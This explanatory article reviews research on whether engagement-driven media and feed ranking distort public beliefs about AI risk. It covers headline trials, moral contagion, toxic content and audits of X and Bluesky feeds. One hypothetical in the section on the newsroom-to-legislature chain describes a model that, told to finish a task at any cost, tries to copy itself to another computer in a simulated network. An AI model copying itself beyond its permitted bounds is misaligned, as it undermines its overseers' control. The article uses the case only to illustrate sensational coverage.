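# How engagement-driven media distorts public beliefs about AI risk

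## What does it mean to say that media distort beliefs about AI risk?

Engagement-driven media are news sites and social platforms that earn more when they get more attention. Editors and ranking software therefore tend to favour whatever audiences click, watch and share. A common worry is that this gives the public a wrong picture of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Alarming stories may spread further than dull ones and make the danger look larger than it is, or entertainment may crowd out technical warnings and make it look smaller. Researchers have studied political posts far more often than posts about AI, so much of the argument relies on findings about other subjects, which may not apply to AI.

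"AI risk" is itself a loose label. The public hears mainly about these kinds:

- Loss of control and extinction: AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people cannot stop them, which at worst is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
- Job loss: employers use AI for work that they now pay people to do.
- Misuse: criminals, states or lone attackers use AI for fraud, hacking or weapons.
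- Deepfakes: people use AI to fabricate convincing video, audio or pictures of real people.
- Energy and water use: the data centres that train and run AI draw on electricity grids and water supplies.

The claim that media exaggerate AI risk can be tested only if it specifies which harm they exaggerate, because people worry about several. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) reviews surveys in which Americans and Europeans report concern about privacy violations, lost jobs and weaker human oversight, even while they see benefits in medicine and transport. Coverage could exaggerate one danger and understate another, since a newsroom that runs six deepfake stories in a week has less space for other risks.

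### Why attention pays

Advertising is the clearest case. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that advertising brought in $59.36 billion of its $60.80 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, or about 97.6%. On an earnings call in January, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, named engaging experiences for users and the company's skill at making money from that engagement as the two main drivers of revenue (Meta, 2026). She credited changes made in late 2025 with a 7% rise in views of non-advertising posts and videos on Facebook, and with the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two years.

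However, advertisers do not all buy the same thing. According to a paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, YouTube and TikTok typically charge for each view of an advertisement, while Facebook and X more often charge when a user does something, such as clicking a link. Charging per view rewards platforms for long sessions, while charging per action rewards them for user activity. A slow, sober documentary about AI might therefore do well on a platform that charges per view and badly on one that charges per action.

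Subscriptions change the incentive to seek attention but don't remove it. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reports that digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of the paper's $768.5 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 55%. Subscribers have to think the paper is worth keeping, so a misleading headline can hurt it in a way that it wouldn't hurt a site that depends on single clicks. But the paper still seeks engagement. *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, telling investors that the company expects its investment in video to increase engagement and, over time, income.

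### How a feed ranks by predicted engagement

Engagement means anything users do with content that a platform can count, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a platform builds for each user. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes three stages in building one. Software first picks candidates from the platform's stock, which may contain hundreds of thousands of items. It then scores each candidate. Finally, it assembles the list, mostly in order of score, while spacing out posts by the same author and adding advertisements.

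The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why the score is based on engagement. A company wants revenue and returning users, but it has no good way to trace either to the choice to show a particular post. Clicks and watch time give it immediate feedback on every post, so it uses engagement as a proxy for those goals.

X, formerly Twitter, has published a description of how this works in its For You feed. A model based on Grok, the company's AI model, predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, and the score is a weighted combination of those probabilities:

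$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k \mid u,i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* the post, *k* an action and *w* the weight the company gives that action. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen actions. They include likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which are negative signals.

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Two posts describe the same AI safety test, one calmly and one in alarm.

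| Action | Weight | Chance for calm post | Chance for alarmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 5% | 4% |
| Reply | 10 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Repost | 5 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Report | −100 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.150 | 0.265 |

The alarmed post ranks higher although fewer people like it. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the calm post ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 against 0.085. The order depends on how users behave and which behaviour the company chooses to reward, and the formula has no term for alarm.

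*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities. It concludes that most large platforms rank primarily by predicted engagement, but that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, some of which reward quality. Rewarding quality need not cost a platform money in the long run. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and grew within three months.

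The commercial case for engagement-based ranking is strong. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram began showing some users posts in roughly newest-first order, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. But time spent is a poor guide to what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them.

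### Five links from the newsroom to the legislature

The full claim that media distort beliefs about AI risk depends on five linked steps: what people produce, what editors and algorithms select, what audiences see, what they come to believe, and what reaches policymakers. An incentive alone does not show that the public's beliefs are distorted.

Suppose an AI company publishes a 90-page report on a new model, and a reporter has one afternoon to write about it. In one of the report's 400 tests, engineers told the model to finish its task at any cost, and it tried to copy itself to another computer inside a simulated network but failed.

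Production introduces distortion if the hope of clicks leads her to write "AI tries to escape lab" and leave out the engineers' instruction and the other 399 tests. If she reports the test accurately, the chain breaks at this first step. She could also make the opposite error and write only about the model's new features. This is plausible, since *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people portray language models in health, summarises earlier research as showing that media tend to be positive about emerging technology.

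The story then competes for places in feeds, alongside a few hundred users' posts about it, some sober and some frantic. Selection distorts if the frantic posts are amplified more, meaning that people see them more than they would under a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. A platform can prevent this by changing its ranking weights, as Facebook did in 2021 when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. A football clip may also outrank every version of the story, so that people don't see the danger even though nobody has exaggerated it.

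Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites to explain why the order of posts matters so much. In the invented case, the distortion spreads if a million people see the headline and few read as far as the paragraph about the other tests. It does not spread if the only people who see the headline are specialists who have already read the report.

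The step people most often take for granted is that coverage changes beliefs. Suppose a reader raises her estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control this century from 10% to 15%. She may have fallen into selection neglect, which means treating what she happens to see as a fair sample. Another reader, who expects headlines to exaggerate, may not change his estimate at all. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes can alter what users report experiencing, such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarisation by enough for a typical experiment to detect. Those attitudes don't include beliefs about AI, and an effect too small to detect may still add up over years, so the finding leaves open whether coverage changes beliefs about AI risk.

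Media can also mislead a reader about what other people believe, even if her own estimate of the risk doesn't change. Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* describes recent research suggesting that when algorithms amplify extreme political views, people begin to think the two camps are further apart than they are. According to the same article, it is hotly contested whether this amplification actually makes people more polarised.

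Finally, the reader's 15% estimate can influence a legislature only if the reader expresses it through a poll, a letter or a vote, and a pollster may ask about jobs instead. The news can also influence legislators directly. A senator who sees the headline "AI tries to escape lab" can draft a bill about a danger that most voters never noticed.

Distortion can grow or shrink at every step. If each of the four links after production passed on half of the distortion that entered it, one sixteenth would remain at the end. So researchers can't infer the effect on policy from the effect on sharing, however well they have measured sharing.

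### The four parts of a risk belief

"What people believe" can also mean several things that surveys often merge: the probability people give to a harm, how much they worry about it, the priority they give it over other problems, and the policy they want. A person can easily be high on some of these and low on others. A retired engineer may put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, not worry about it, and rank it below health care, yet still want a treaty because a 1% chance of everyone dying means a very large number of expected deaths. Her neighbour may put the chance at 30% and feel dread, but oppose regulation because he expects governments to make things worse.

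Media could change any one of the four without changing the others. Weeks of coverage of a single incident might raise the priority people give to AI by keeping the subject on their minds (its salience), without changing their estimate of the danger. A frightening deepfake might raise worry and nothing else. A party leader's speech might change which law the party's supporters want, but not how likely they think the harm is.

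*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured people's risk estimates, their confidence and the priority they gave the issue separately. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median probability that people gave to existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. Confidence and priority shifted too, and afterwards 96% agreed that the issue should be a global priority. The shifts in probability and confidence were only weakly correlated (0.29). People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less.

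These people chose to attend a talk rather than coming across the material in a feed, so the figures are no guide to the general public. The wording also matters, because someone can assign a 70% probability to catastrophe if development goes unimpeded but a much lower probability overall because she expects governments to impede it. A headline that dropped the condition would misreport her view.

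Of the four, only the probability can be false in the ordinary sense. Worry can be out of proportion, and a priority or a policy can rest on a false premise, but calling any of these three mistaken requires a standard that facts alone don't provide.

### Calibration, bias and spread

The usual standard for judging probabilities is calibration, the match between the chances people state and how often the events happen. If a person gives each of 100 events a 20% chance and 20 happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If 40 happen, she underestimated the risk. Some mismatch is due to luck. If the events are independent and 20% is right, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so 17 or 25 would be unremarkable, but 40 would be five standard deviations above the expected 20.

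This definition is hard to apply to AI harms. They may not be independent, since one capable model could cause many of them at once, and a count of 40 would then be weaker evidence against her. Extinction could happen only once, so there is no series of 100 cases to count. Researchers can check calibration on smaller questions, such as whether employment in some occupation falls by a stated date, but for extinction they have to rely on arguments and comparison with expert forecasts.

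Whether media changed a belief and whether that belief is wrong are separate questions. If the true rate is 40% and the public's estimate starts at 20%, sensational stories that raise the estimate to 35% have made it more accurate, though for poor reasons. The public may also be badly wrong because of films or guesswork, even if feeds had no influence.

Distortion can be measured in a population's average belief or in its members' individual beliefs, and the results can differ. Suppose the best available estimate of the chance of some harm is 20%. In one town, everybody says 30%. In another, half the residents say 5% and half say 35%. The second town's average is right, but each resident is off by 15 points, compared with 10 in the first town. A population's average squared error is the square of its bias (how far the average is off) plus its variance (how widely people's estimates scatter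 around that average), which gives 10² + 0 = 100 for the first town and 0 + 15² = 225 for the second.

Media could shift the average belief about AI risk or widen the spread of beliefs. An exaggerated story that everyone reads could shift the average. Personalized feeds that match people's existing level of worry could push their beliefs further apart, and may leave the average unchanged. Some spread is reasonable because people have different information and experts disagree. It is excessive when it is wider than those differences justify, but that threshold is hard to measure.

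Most surveys would not detect the second pattern in any detail. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, researchers studying attitudes to AI almost always look for relations between variables across a whole sample, a method that cannot detect groups who combine their concerns in different ways. If such groups exist, a legislator who sees only the average may be seeing an opinion that nobody holds, like the 20% in the second town.

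## Do negative and outraged messages spread further?

The example of two posts about the same AI safety test relies on the assumption that people reply to and repost alarming messages more readily than calm ones. One psychological reason to expect this is negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to equally strong good news. Another is moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with blame for a person or group. People may share outrage to show whose side they are on. The main studies cover politics, the COVID-19 pandemic and human-interest stories, and none examines stories about AI separately.

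### Negative headlines and clicks

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for headlines designed to attract clicks. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones by showing different versions to visitors at random and comparing click-through rates, the share of displays that led to a click. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from 2013 to 2015. The trials covered about 105,000 headline versions, which were shown more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times.

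The researchers counted how many words in each headline appear in a standard list of 744 negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and did the same with a list of 620 positive words. They divided each count by the headline's length and fitted this model:

$$\text{logit}(\theta_{ij})=\alpha+\alpha_i+\beta_1\,\text{Positive}_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{Negative}_{ij}+\text{controls}$$

Here θ is the probability that a visitor clicks on headline *j* for story *i*, and the controls are the headline's length, its complexity and the age of the site. The term αᵢ gives each story its own baseline, because some stories interest people more than others whatever the headline. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

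The 2.3% is a relative change. Visitors clicked on about 1.54% of all impressions, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.58%. The regression used only the 12,448 trials that remained after filtering, where the average rate was 1.39% and one more negative word would raise it to 1.42%. Either way, the gain is three or four clicks per 10,000 impressions. That barely changes the chance that any one reader clicks, but it can matter to a large site because it adds up to about 130,000 clicks across 370 million impressions.

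Random assignment makes the visitors who saw different headlines comparable, but the headlines themselves may have differed in more than negativity. Editors wrote each headline in full instead of changing only the negative words, so a headline with "awful" in it may also be more specific or more intriguing.

Robertson and colleagues found that sad words in headlines raised clicks, fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect, although they had predicted that all three would raise clicks. Moral words also lowered clicks, by more than negative words raised them. These results are less secure than the main finding, since the fear score correlated only weakly (0.29) with how fearful human readers judged the headlines to be. Still, on this evidence a headline about a frightening AI system wouldn't have an obvious advantage in clicks.

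Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that visitors may not have been randomly assigned in 22% of its trials. The likely cause was a caching service that served everybody the same version of a page until the stored copy expired. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without the suspect trials and got nearly identical results.

Upworthy has objected that the data are ten years old, the effects are modest, and a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. The age of the data matters because later headlines drew fewer clicks than earlier ones even during the trials, and Robertson and colleagues think the novelty of clickbait may have been wearing off.

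A larger problem is that Upworthy is only one site. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 randomised headline trials from 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording, but large differences between platforms. Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, suggest that readers' goals explain these differences. People who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, even when the topic was important to society. People who wanted enjoyment sometimes found the same language more appealing.

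If Upworthy's visitors mostly wanted entertainment, the two sets of trials are compatible. Alarmed headlines about AI would then gain clicks on some sites and lose them on others, such as a specialist newspaper whose readers want to know what a new model can do. Individuals also differ. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) tracked about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how much they tended to choose negative stories. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a group of readers who see a lot of alarming news because they keep choosing it.

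### Negative news and sharing

Sharing is public, unlike clicking. Robertson and colleagues point out that people share only a fraction of what they read, and that concern for reputation or group identity influences what they share. Sharing also does more than clicking to spread a story, because it shows the story to people who were not looking for it.

The estimates for sharing are larger than those for clicks, but they conflict. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) matched 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. However, the study compared different stories, while Upworthy compared headlines for the same story. Negative articles include reports of wars and epidemics, which people may share because they are important. Similarly,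 users who share a report of a real AI accident more than a report of a routine product launch may be showing good judgement.

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, used software to identify negative posts among 6.1 million Facebook posts published by 97 news organisations in six countries between 2020 and 2024. About 12.6% were negative. These got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant overall difference in shares. These gaps were slightly larger for political news.

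The two studies measured different behaviour. Talaga and colleagues measured responses to news organisations' own Facebook posts, while the study of links measured which articles users linked to in their posts. A grim story may get little response on a newsroom's page even while readers share the link themselves. "Negative" is also a broad category that includes both obituaries and furious accusations, and people may respond to these very differently.

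### Moral outrage and retweets

The most disputed finding in this field concerns moral language. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that were on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each of these moral-emotional words was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. The effect multiplies, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get about 12 with one such word and 14.4 with two. The words increased spread more within liberal and conservative networks than between them, so much of the extra reach was among people on the tweet author's side.

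Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result from the original data and applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. As a deliberately absurd test, they also checked whether the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet predicted retweets.

| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Change in retweets per moral-emotional word | Change in retweets per X, Y or Z |
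|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | no clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | no clear effect | −11% |

Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in two of the six collections, and the letters did so in four. In five of the six, the letter count was a better predictor than the count of moral-emotional words on its own. The letter Z is not a plausible cause of retweets, but longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may partly explain the correlation. Almost anything can correlate with retweets in a very large collection of messages, so a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence that moral language makes messages spread.

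The results also depended on choices about which researchers could reasonably disagree. A handful of tweets get tens of thousands of retweets while most get hardly any, and there is no agreed rule for whether to keep the extreme cases. When Burton and colleagues analyzed the COVID-19 data with the original study's controls, such as the author's number of followers, the 15% increase fell to 1% and was no longer statistically significant. They then ran dozens of defensible versions of the analysis on the three largest collections, and the typical effect of moral-emotional words was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller report but slightly negative for #MeToo. The word lists are also unreliable. They were good at picking out tweets that human readers considered moral in a #MeToo collection, but little better than chance in a collection of hate speech.

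The original team responded with much more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 messages, with a preregistered analysis plan, and found a 15% increase in sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated a 12% increase (95% confidence interval: 6% to 19%). The effect also appeared when they used the language model GPT-3.5 instead of a word list to measure moral-emotional content.

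In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, which is still in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the nine disputed collections using labels from another language model. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of them, in some cases more than three times as many. These ratios aren't comparable with the 12% figure, because they are for moral content in general rather than for each additional moral-emotional word. The language model agreed with human readers on whether a tweet had moral content 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the word lists, which agreed 68% to 70% of the time.

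After this exchange, the correlation looks real, but it is smaller than first estimated and varies a great deal by subject. The evidence that the wording causes the retweets is weaker, because pooling millions of messages makes a correlation more precise but doesn't remove its confounders. People write "kill" and "protest" about momentous events, which attract retweets however people describe them. Burton and colleagues accept that moral contagion may well exist and that laboratory work seems to support it, but they object to relying on observational data alone to show it.

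If the effect does carry over to AI, it should favour stories with a wrongdoer and a victim, such as "Company hid AI danger from the public". A story like "Researchers can't yet explain why the model behaves this way" has neither and should spread less, though the risk it describes may be more serious.

### Hostility and toxic posts

Moral outrage usually has a target, and the target may matter more than the negative tone. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy archive for words that refer to social groups. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, group language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to their sum. Negativity about a group the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with only 1.6% for negativity about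 the reader's own group.

A 14.1% increase raises the click rate from 1.39% to about 1.59%, or 20 more clicks per 10,000 impressions. This is still small, but it is several times the effect of one negative word. In their review of earlier work, Talaga and colleagues note that users also share negative news more than positive news, especially when it is about political opponents. On American Facebook and Twitter, mentioning opponents predicts sharing better than emotional wording does.

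Debates about AI involve many opposing groups, including technology billionaires, "doomers", foreign laboratories and regulators. These findings suggest that a post attacking one of these groups would spread further than a post about the underlying risk. People could then see much more about who is to blame for AI than about how likely the harm is.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested how hostile material affects the time people spend on a platform, which headline trials can't show. According to an account by one of the researchers in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of them. Text counted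 as toxic if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. An early draft of the paper put the toxic share at 6.6% of the content the platforms displayed.

When the extension hid toxic content, people used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9% less time a day, and they saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. A combined index of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which would move a user from the 50th to about the 48th percentile if engagement followed a bell curve. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. Users' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

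To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 participants. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts again, and the answers showed that some toxic posts left people worse off. It seems that hostility can hold people's attention by making them curious, even when they don't enjoy it.

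This is stronger causal evidence than any count of retweets, because the researchers randomly varied what people saw in their real feeds. But the filter targeted rudeness rather than alarm, so it would have let through a sober warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The experiment supports the view that platforms gain from quarrels about AI, but it doesn't directly test whether they gain from fear of AI.

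### Engagement with low-quality news

Alarmed and hostile posts would do less harm to public beliefs if they were accurate. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, examined whether posts get more engagement when they link to less reliable sources. They collected every post that linked to a news site in January 2024 on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, more than 10 million in total. Each site's quality score combined ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

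The study compared posts by the same user, since users with more followers tend to get more engagement whatever they post. On all seven platforms, a user's posts with lower-quality links drew more likes and reshares. The gap in engagement between the lowest-quality and highest-quality sites was about 7%. The effect of political slant depended on the platform, with conservative news doing better where most news was conservative and liberal news doing better where most was liberal.

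People posted far more links to high-quality news, so those posts drew far more engagement in total, even though each low-quality post had a 7% advantage. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. Likes and reshares therefore overstate how many extra views each low-quality post got.

The pattern held even on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, so users' preferences alone may explain it. Testing whether ranking adds to those preferences requires comparing what the same people see under different feeds. The ratings also apply to whole sites rather than individual articles, so the study would count a poor story about AI as high quality if it appeared in a reliable newspaper.

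### Arousal, fear and triumph

Some of the conflicting findings on negativity make more sense if messages spread because of arousal, meaning how stirred up a feeling leaves a person. Anger, fear and awe are high in arousal, while sadness and contentment are low. In a 2012 study, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found that awe spreads too. According to *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations*, they concluded that high-arousal emotions drive spread whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, while sadness may hold it back. If so, a broad category of "negative news" mixes stories that people pass on with stories that they don't, and its average effect could easily be near zero.

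Some later work fits this account, at least on the negative side. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 30 million tweets by more than 180 news organisations between 2011 and 2020, in which posts both negative and high in arousal were the most likely to go viral. The Upworthy trials don't fit, since sadness raised clicks and fear lowered them. This may be because the trials measured private clicks rather than shares. People can read a sad story without wanting to share it, and can share a frightening one as a warning.

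Positive messages may spread better in science news than in political news. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research articles about COVID-19. Each additional positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect. The study counted all positive words, so it didn't test awe or excitement specifically. But announcements of AI research probably resemble these tweets more than they resemble tweets about gun control, so triumphant stories about AI have a good chance of spreading. Stories about AI and layoffs, elections or regulation are closer to politics, where angry messages have spread more.

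Whether audiences favour negativity or arousal affects the public's picture of AI. Suppose newsrooms publish 100 stories about AI: 25 frightening, 50 measured and 25 triumphant. Suppose also that the favoured kind gets twice as many shares per story, close to the ratio of 1.91 for links to negative articles.

| | Frightening | Measured | Triumphant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories published | 25% | 50% | 25% |
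| Shares, if people favour negativity | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Shares, if people favour arousal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If people favour negative stories, frightening ones make up more of what circulates, and AI looks more dangerous than it does across all published stories. If they favour emotionally arousing stories, frightening and triumphant ones gain equally, while measured coverage falls from half of the total to a third. Where feeds match people's existing views, this second shift could push beliefs about AI risk further apart without changing the average.

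The assumption that arousal doubles sharing is generous. The pooled estimate for one moral-emotional word is a 12% increase. If arousal had an effect of that size, stories with a measured tone would fall only from 50% to about 47% of shares. That shift would matter little in one round of sharing, but it could grow if people favored arousing stories each time they passed them on.

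## Do ranking algorithms add to the effect?

To test whether ranking algorithms have an effect beyond users' own preferences, researchers compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed for the same person, or randomly assign people to different feeds. Headline trials and retweet counts can't separate the two influences. Studies on Twitter (now X) and Bluesky find that engagement-based ranking increases the anger and hostility in what people see. It is less clear whether ranking also changes what they think, and the experiments concern politics rather than AI.

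### How an audit separates ranking from taste

Suppose that 10% of the posts from the accounts a user follows are angry. A chronological feed shows the newest of those posts first, so about 10% of it will be angry too, because of the accounts the user chose to follow. If 15% of the same user's ranked feed is angry, ranking has increased the share of angry posts by half. An audit repeats this comparison for hundreds of users. Each user follows the same accounts in both feeds, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the result.

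The audit's comparison of ranked and chronological feeds has two weaknesses. First, users choose which accounts to follow, but that choice doesn't show which posts they prefer. Someone may follow a friend for holiday photographs but enjoy the friend's political rants more, and ranking would then serve a real preference. Researchers can check this by asking users which posts they want to see. Second, the algorithm partly shapes the chronological feed too, since people often follow accounts they discovered in a ranked feed. If ranking has already led someone to follow angrier accounts, the audit understates its total effect.

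### Anger and hostility on Twitter

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and judged which emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

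Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, users felt worse about their own political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). Results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the users, judged the tweets.

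More than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed expressed anger, and ranking raised that share by only about a fifth. Most of the anger came from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

The finding on anxiety is the most relevant to fear of AI. Fearful words lowered clicks in the Upworthy trials, but Twitter's ranking favoured anxious tweets. Readers of the ranked tweets felt both more anxious and happier, each by 0.12 standard deviations. This fits the idea that arousal, rather than negativity alone, helps posts spread.

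Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, but users liked the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm therefore probably wasn't just serving political tastes that users couldn't express through the accounts they followed.

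Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by what the user wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could therefore be calmer without being more balanced. For example, someone who thinks AI risk is hype might ask to see fewer warnings.

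Engagement-based ranking increased users' exposure to their political opponents, who wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one. A user who dismisses AI risk might likewise see more warnings in a ranked feed, though perhaps the most irritating ones.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit examined the algorithm at only one point in time, although the company changes it often.

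### Why replies may pull a feed away from users' values

Ranking may promote posts that people dislike, because people often reply to posts to object to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts that participants followed, and the researchers measured which of these posts the ranked feed was more likely to show. They left out posts from other accounts, so those posts can't explain the result.

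The researchers scored how well each user's values matched those in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match was positive for posts from accounts the user followed (0.30) but negative for the values that ranking amplified (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight positive match for Republicans. Participants believed that the feed favoured values a little like their own, so they didn't notice how far it departed from them and couldn't easily correct for it.

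Likes and reposts matched users' values much better than replies did:

| Action | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. A high weight on replies also put the alarmed post first in the earlier example of two posts about an AI safety test.

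Epstein and colleagues did not test this feedback loop causally. Their records of individual behaviour are also limited to 961 labelled actions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures for replies are based on only about 65 actions.

X may also have weakened the loop since then. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had led people to see more ragebait (posts that provoke anger). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that in July 2026 X began giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the 2024 figures no longer describe X's feed.

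The ranking also amplified posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature, which could affect which AI risks people hear about. If the same pattern holds for AI, the ranking would favour a post about AI as a threat to national security over one about data centres' water use. However, the study did not analyse posts about AI separately, and the effects of individual values were small.

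### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can rarely control a commercial platform's algorithm. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people build their own feeds, and William Brady and colleagues used this feature in an experiment published in Nature in 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

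- The engagement-based feed imitated the ranking on platforms such as X and Facebook.
- The chronological feed served as the baseline.
- The "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of extreme users, who post far more toxic material than the average person.

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed amplified toxic political posts and posts with moral, emotional or group-related content. Moral outrage and political content increased the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a 57.3% increase for political posts after the election, so the nearly 80% figure probably refers to outrage.

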